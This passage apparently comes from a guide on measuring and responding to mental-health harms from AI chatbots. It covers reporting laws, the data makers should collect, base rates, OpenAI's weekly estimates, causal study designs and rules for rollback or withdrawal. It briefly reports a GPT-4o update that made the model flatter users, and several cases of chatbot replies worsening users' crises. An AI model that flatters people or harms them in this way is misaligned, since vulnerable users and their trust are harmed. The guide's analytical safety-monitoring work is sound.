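| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | August 2, 2025 |
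| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring or emergency triage | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 days for a death | August 2, 2026, in the original law |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, and the safety procedures in use | July 1, 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The rules would apply by December 2, 2027, at the latest for the listed uses, and by August 2, 2028, at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices. A maker should check which date now applies. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for such models.

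The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, even if the AI caused it only indirectly, so it would cover many of the harms discussed here. But a text chatbot that offers company or help with stress will usually fall outside the Act's list of high-risk systems. If a small firm builds such a chatbot on a large company's model, the large company may have to report serious incidents, but the small firm does not, even though it is more likely to hear about them.

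California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, except for its yearly reporting requirement. It requires operators to have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

The yearly count of referrals will be the first public figure of its kind, but it will be hard to interpret. Suppose an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next. It may have twice as many users, a more sensitive detector or a chatbot that is making people worse. The count also leaves out people in danger whom the software missed. To interpret it, a reviewer would need the number of users, the amount of use and an estimate of missed cases, none of which the law requires.

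### The minimum data an unregulated maker should collect

A maker with no legal duty to report can still collect enough data to notice a serious problem. It needs at least the following.

| Data | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Users, sessions and hours each month, by age group and version, with separate figures for the heaviest users | Turns every other count into a rate |
| Versions | The date and content of each change to the model, instructions and filters | Shows whether harm rose after a change |
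| Reports of harm | What happened, when, how serious it was, who reported it and which version the person used | Catches rare and unexpected harms |
| Automated alerts | How many there were, how many a clinician confirmed and what help the user got | Shows how well the guardrail works |
| Random sample | Problems in conversations that set off no alert | Estimates what the guardrail misses |
| Follow-up | Answers to the same health questions at sign-up and after one, six and twelve months | Finds slow harm, and harm to people who have left |

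Staff should record reports of harm even if they doubt the product caused it. If they keep only the reports that seem convincing, they will probably discard the early reports of any harm they did not expect. Families and doctors also need a way to report harm without an account, because a person in crisis may be unable to report it themselves.

Even a small charity can manage the random sample, since reading 500 conversations a month at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. If a year's 6,000 conversations contain no serious failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 2,000, as long as the conversations come from many different users and the readers miss few failures.

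The closest equivalent to a hip implant registry is a follow-up study of users. The maker could invite a random group of new users to join when they sign up, and keep contacting them after they stop using the product. If 1,000 people join and 600 answer after a year, a harm that none of the 600 report probably affects fewer than 0.5 percent of people like them. The 400 who didn't answer may be worse off, so the maker should try to reach at least some of them by phone. Some may have died, so researchers could also check official death records, such as the National Death Index in the United States, with users' consent.

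This surveillance means keeping sensitive information about people who may have chosen a chatbot for its privacy. The maker can reduce the risk by asking for consent, removing names before anyone reads a conversation, and deleting the text once staff have recorded the result. Some users will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. The maker can still count their sessions and alerts without keeping the text.

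## Decide what a report of harm calls for

Any product with enough users will have some who fall ill, attempt suicide or die, even if it harms nobody. Its maker can therefore object that reports of such cases reflect only how many people use it. This objection is often partly right, so a reviewer needs to distinguish the number of cases, the rate among users, and any excess over what would be expected without the product.

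The count is the number of cases among users, and the rate is the count divided by the exposure. The base rate is how often the event would occur among the same people if they did not use the product. Only the excess, which is the rate minus the base rate, measures the product's effect.

For example, 2.2 million American adults attempted suicide in 2024, according to the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*. That is about 0.8 percent of adults. The table uses this base rate for a hypothetical general chatbot and a higher one for an app whose users all have depression, also hypothetical.

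| | General chatbot | Depression app |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20,000 |
| Suicide attempts in a year (count) | 80,000 | 800 |
| Rate | 0.8% | 4% |
| Base rate for these users | 0.8% | 3% |
| Excess | None | 1 percentage point, or 200 attempts |

The chatbot's users made 100 times as many attempts as the app's users, but only the app raised the rate. The base rate has to come from people similar to the users. A reviewer who compared the app's users with all American adults would put the excess at 640 attempts instead of 200.

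### Suicides among 100 million users

*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicides in 2025. That is 14.3 per 100,000 people in a population of about 342 million.

Suppose 100 million Americans use a chatbot and, without it, would die by suicide at the national rate. If the chatbot had no effect, about 14,300 of them would die by suicide each year, or 39 a day. A newspaper could report a new case every day for a year and cover less than 3 percent of the deaths. So even a long list of deaths can't show that the chatbot raised the rate.

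The same arithmetic does little to show that the chatbot is safe, though. If it raised the rate by 1 percent, 143 more people would die each year, but the rise would be very hard to see because the yearly total could easily be 200 higher or lower than expected by chance alone. Nobody knows the base rate among users precisely enough to detect such a rise, either. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives an age-adjusted national rate of 13.7 per 100,000 for 2024. Using 13.7 instead of 14.3 lowers the expected number of deaths among 100 million people by 600, about four times the 143-death rise.

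The excess is also a net figure. If conversations with the chatbot prevented 300 suicides and contributed to 143, the overall rate would fall, but the maker should still find and fix whatever contributed to the 143.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, for the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then and for one billion. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had passed one billion weekly users by September 2026. The last column assumes the percentages have not changed.

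| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign, so adding them up would count those people twice.

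OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like, had outside clinicians check them, and used software to look for the signs in real conversations. Such software produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 700 of every million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania. If the software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users, it will flag about 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false alarms but gave no figure for them. It also warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable.

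The first two rows can't show whether ChatGPT caused anything. They include people who were suicidal before they opened the app and people who got good advice from it. For a rough comparison, 4.6 million American adults, or about 1.7 percent, planned a suicide attempt in 2024, according to the CDC page. If each of them told a chatbot about it in only one week of the year, the weekly share would be 0.03 percent, a fifth of OpenAI's figure. But this gap doesn't show an excess among ChatGPT users, because people may plan for many weeks, OpenAI's category is broader, and its users live all over the world.

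Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different because its base rate is zero among people who don't use it. Whether the attachment does harm is an open question, and depends on what it replaces in the person's life.

OpenAI's test error rates are also easy to mistake for failure rates in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 percent of the time. Multiplied by 1.2 million people, that would be 108,000 failures a week. But the 9 percent apparently comes from a test that OpenAI deliberately filled with hard cases, where the new model met OpenAI's standards 91 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use.

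### A review of 119 papers

Independent research has not filled the gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and included 119.

| Subject | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments, without new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested chatbots' replies to prepared questions |
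| Weaker thinking skills | 15 | A mix, including three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 measured use and symptoms once and looked for a correlation |
| Psychosis | 7 | Six arguments and one test of replies |

Diel and colleagues found it unclear how often most of these harms occur and how badly they affect users. A test can show that a chatbot gives a bad reply, but a real user might ignore the reply. The tests usually start a new conversation, while real users have long histories with the product.

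The evidence is strongest for thinking skills, where experiments found that people performed worse after handing a task to a chatbot. It is weakest for psychosis, and the preprint *Digital Adverse Events* objects to the phrase "AI-induced psychosis" because it implies a cause the evidence does not support.

Differing definitions add to the confusion. In one survey covered by the review, 76 percent of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence, about 500 times the share of users in whom OpenAI saw heightened attachment. The survey's questionnaire and OpenAI's software were clearly measuring different things. Diel and colleagues note that nobody has properly checked the questionnaires against clinical assessments.

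The review leaves out research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The reviewers also often disagreed about which papers to include. But their main conclusion is hard to dispute, and it means that someone has to measure the rate of harm for the product in question, because there is no general rate for chatbots to look up.

### How to establish the cause

The right method depends on how quickly the harm appears and how common it is. A high reporting ratio can show where to look, but none of the methods below relies on counting reports.

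Transcripts are best for assessing harm that could follow from a particular reply, such as a dangerous dose or a calorie target for someone with anorexia. They show the reply and what the user had written before it. Several clinicians should read them separately, because clinicians who rated replies about mental health for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A transcript can't show what would have happened without the product. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Someone reading her conversations can judge whether the replies were good, but not whether she would have told a person if she hadn't had a chatbot.

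Still, the maker can learn from a case before anyone settles its cause. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 reported cases into 2,160 simulated scenarios, varying the user's age, sex and income. It ran these on four models and had another model judge the replies, 37 percent of which were rated as making matters worse. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, since every scenario started from a case that had ended badly, and the judge did not see the earlier conversation. But a maker could use such scenarios to check whether its current version would repeat the fault.

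Comparing rates before and after a version change suits harm that appears within days or weeks and is common enough to count. The Ontario researchers similarly compared hospital admissions with the earlier trend. A chatbot's maker could compare confirmed crises per 100,000 users in the eight weeks before and the eight weeks after an update, using the same detection software throughout. Exams, holidays or a celebrity's death could also change the rate in the same weeks.

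Comparing only the replies avoids that problem but can't show whether fewer people came to harm. In August 2026, Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide.

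A staggered release gives the update to a random group of users first, while everyone else keeps the old version for a few weeks. This helps separate the update's effects from those of exams, holidays and other outside events, which affect both groups. Diel and colleagues point out that trials designed to study harm are often unethical. This objection is weaker here, because the maker expects the update to help and would have released it anyway.

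The method needs about 1.1 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.15 to 0.165 percent in the weekly share who show suicidal planning. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but most mental health apps do not. Detecting a 10 percent rise in suicide deaths would take about 11.5 million people in each group for a year, and someone would have to match them to death records. A staggered release also compares only the two versions, so it will find no difference if both make people lonelier by the same amount.

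The last method compares a person's periods of use with their periods of non-use, or heavy use with light use. It suits problems that come and go quickly, such as insomnia, panic or an episode of mania. Each person is their own control, so lasting differences between people, such as a family history of mental illness, can't explain the result.

Suppose 200 users each had one episode of mania last year, and each used the chatbot heavily in 10 of the 52 weeks. If the timing of the episodes were unrelated to heavy use, about 38 would have begun in those weeks. If 80 did, mania was 2.8 times as likely to begin in a week of heavy use as in any other week.

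However, mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so the illness might have caused the heavy use. The reviewer should check whether use rose before the first symptoms. In a study of 3,843 adolescents described by Diel and colleagues, for example, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. The method is also poor at finding slow harm, because loneliness that took a year to build up won't disappear in a week without the app.

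### Match the response to the evidence

A maker can act on a report of harm without proof of what caused it. It needs less evidence for a cheap step that is easy to reverse than for an expensive one.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A plausible report of harm that users could avoid themselves | May do nothing while appearing to solve the problem |
| Age or session limit | Harm or bad replies occur mostly in one age group or in long sessions | Some people lose a use that was helping them |
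| Return of human review | The guardrail misses serious cases, or nobody yet knows the cause | Staff time and users' privacy |
| Rollback | Bad replies or harm increased after an update | Loses the update's improvements |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm that no smaller step controls | Everyone loses the product, including those who rely on it |

The maker then has to check that the response works. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story. Many of them might have stopped anyway, since teenagers' average daily use is under 15 minutes, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group.

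Age limits work only if the system identifies the right users and its protections then work for them. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a version with extra protections, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. None of these conversations triggered an alert to the parent.

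OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Even if OpenAI is right, parents need to know about the delay, because they might link an account because they are worried about that same night.

The institute wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues against keeping them off until adulthood, and notes that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or other practical purposes in a given week. That is a good argument against a complete ban, but a weaker one against restricting conversations about suicide until the alerts work, since homework help could continue.

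Human review may be impossible to restore at full scale. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.5 million people a week who may show suicidal planning would take 125,000 hours a week, or about 3,100 full-time readers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the messages it is supposed to read. A maker that lists human review as its emergency plan should be able to say who would read the conversations and which ones they would read first.

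Of the stronger responses, rollback needs the least evidence, because the developer returns to a version whose behavior it already knows. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days of releasing it, without first showing that the flattery had harmed anyone.

### When withdrawal does harm

Some users rely on a product that others should never have had. Diel and colleagues describe a study that interviewed 58 users of the companion chatbot Soulmate when it shut down. Users compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion on another chatbot, where any protections Soulmate had would no longer apply. The people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more attached than most users, so the study can't show how common this grief was.

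Smaller changes can also harm users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which users of AI companions reported significant distress when the companion's behavior changed. In one of their 18 cases, a 35-year-old man who had become attached to a chatbot experienced delusional grief after the service changed, and became aggressive toward his family and the police. One case can't prove that the change caused this, but it is a reason to plan for the possibility.

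Whether to close a product at once or gradually depends on how much extra harm it causes. Suppose a product causes 20 extra serious harms a year, and 5,000 of its 100,000 users depend on it. If a sudden shutdown seriously harms 1 in 200 of those 5,000, it causes 25 serious harms. Closing over three months allows about 5 more harms from the product. If notice and help finding other support cut the harm from the shutdown to 1 in 1,000, the shutdown adds another 5, so gradual closure is better, with about 10 harms instead of 25. But if the product causes 400 extra harms a year, three more months would cause about 100, and the maker should close it immediately and put its effort into contacting the people who depend on it.

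In either case, the maker can stop new sign-ups on the first day. People who have never used the product don't depend on it, and a smaller group of users is easier to help.

### Set the rules before release

The maker should set these rules before it is under pressure, as with the limits for withdrawing supervision. Losing money or facing a lawsuit can make it delay, while a single terrible story can push it to withdraw something that helps many people.

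Rules also limit false alarms. Suppose a maker checks 20 kinds of harm every week and reacts whenever one exceeds a level it would exceed by chance 5 percent of the time. Even if nothing is wrong, the maker will react about 52 times a year. It should therefore use a low threshold for starting an investigation and a much higher one for withdrawing the product.

A mental health chatbot's rules might include these:

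- If staff confirm that one reply gave instructions for self-harm, they switch off the feature that produced it within a day, whatever the rate.
- If confirmed crises are at least 20 percent more common among users with the new version, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the maker rolls it back within two days.
- If a random sample suggests that the guardrail misses more than 10 percent of crises, staff read more conversations until a new sample shows that it has improved.
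- If serious harm remains above the base rate after these steps, the maker stops new sign-ups and starts closing the product.

The rules should name the person who applies them, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the number of users. They should also set a deadline for the maker to decide, even if the evidence is still incomplete. For a rare harm like suicide, a maker that waits for a clear rise in the rate may wait for years.
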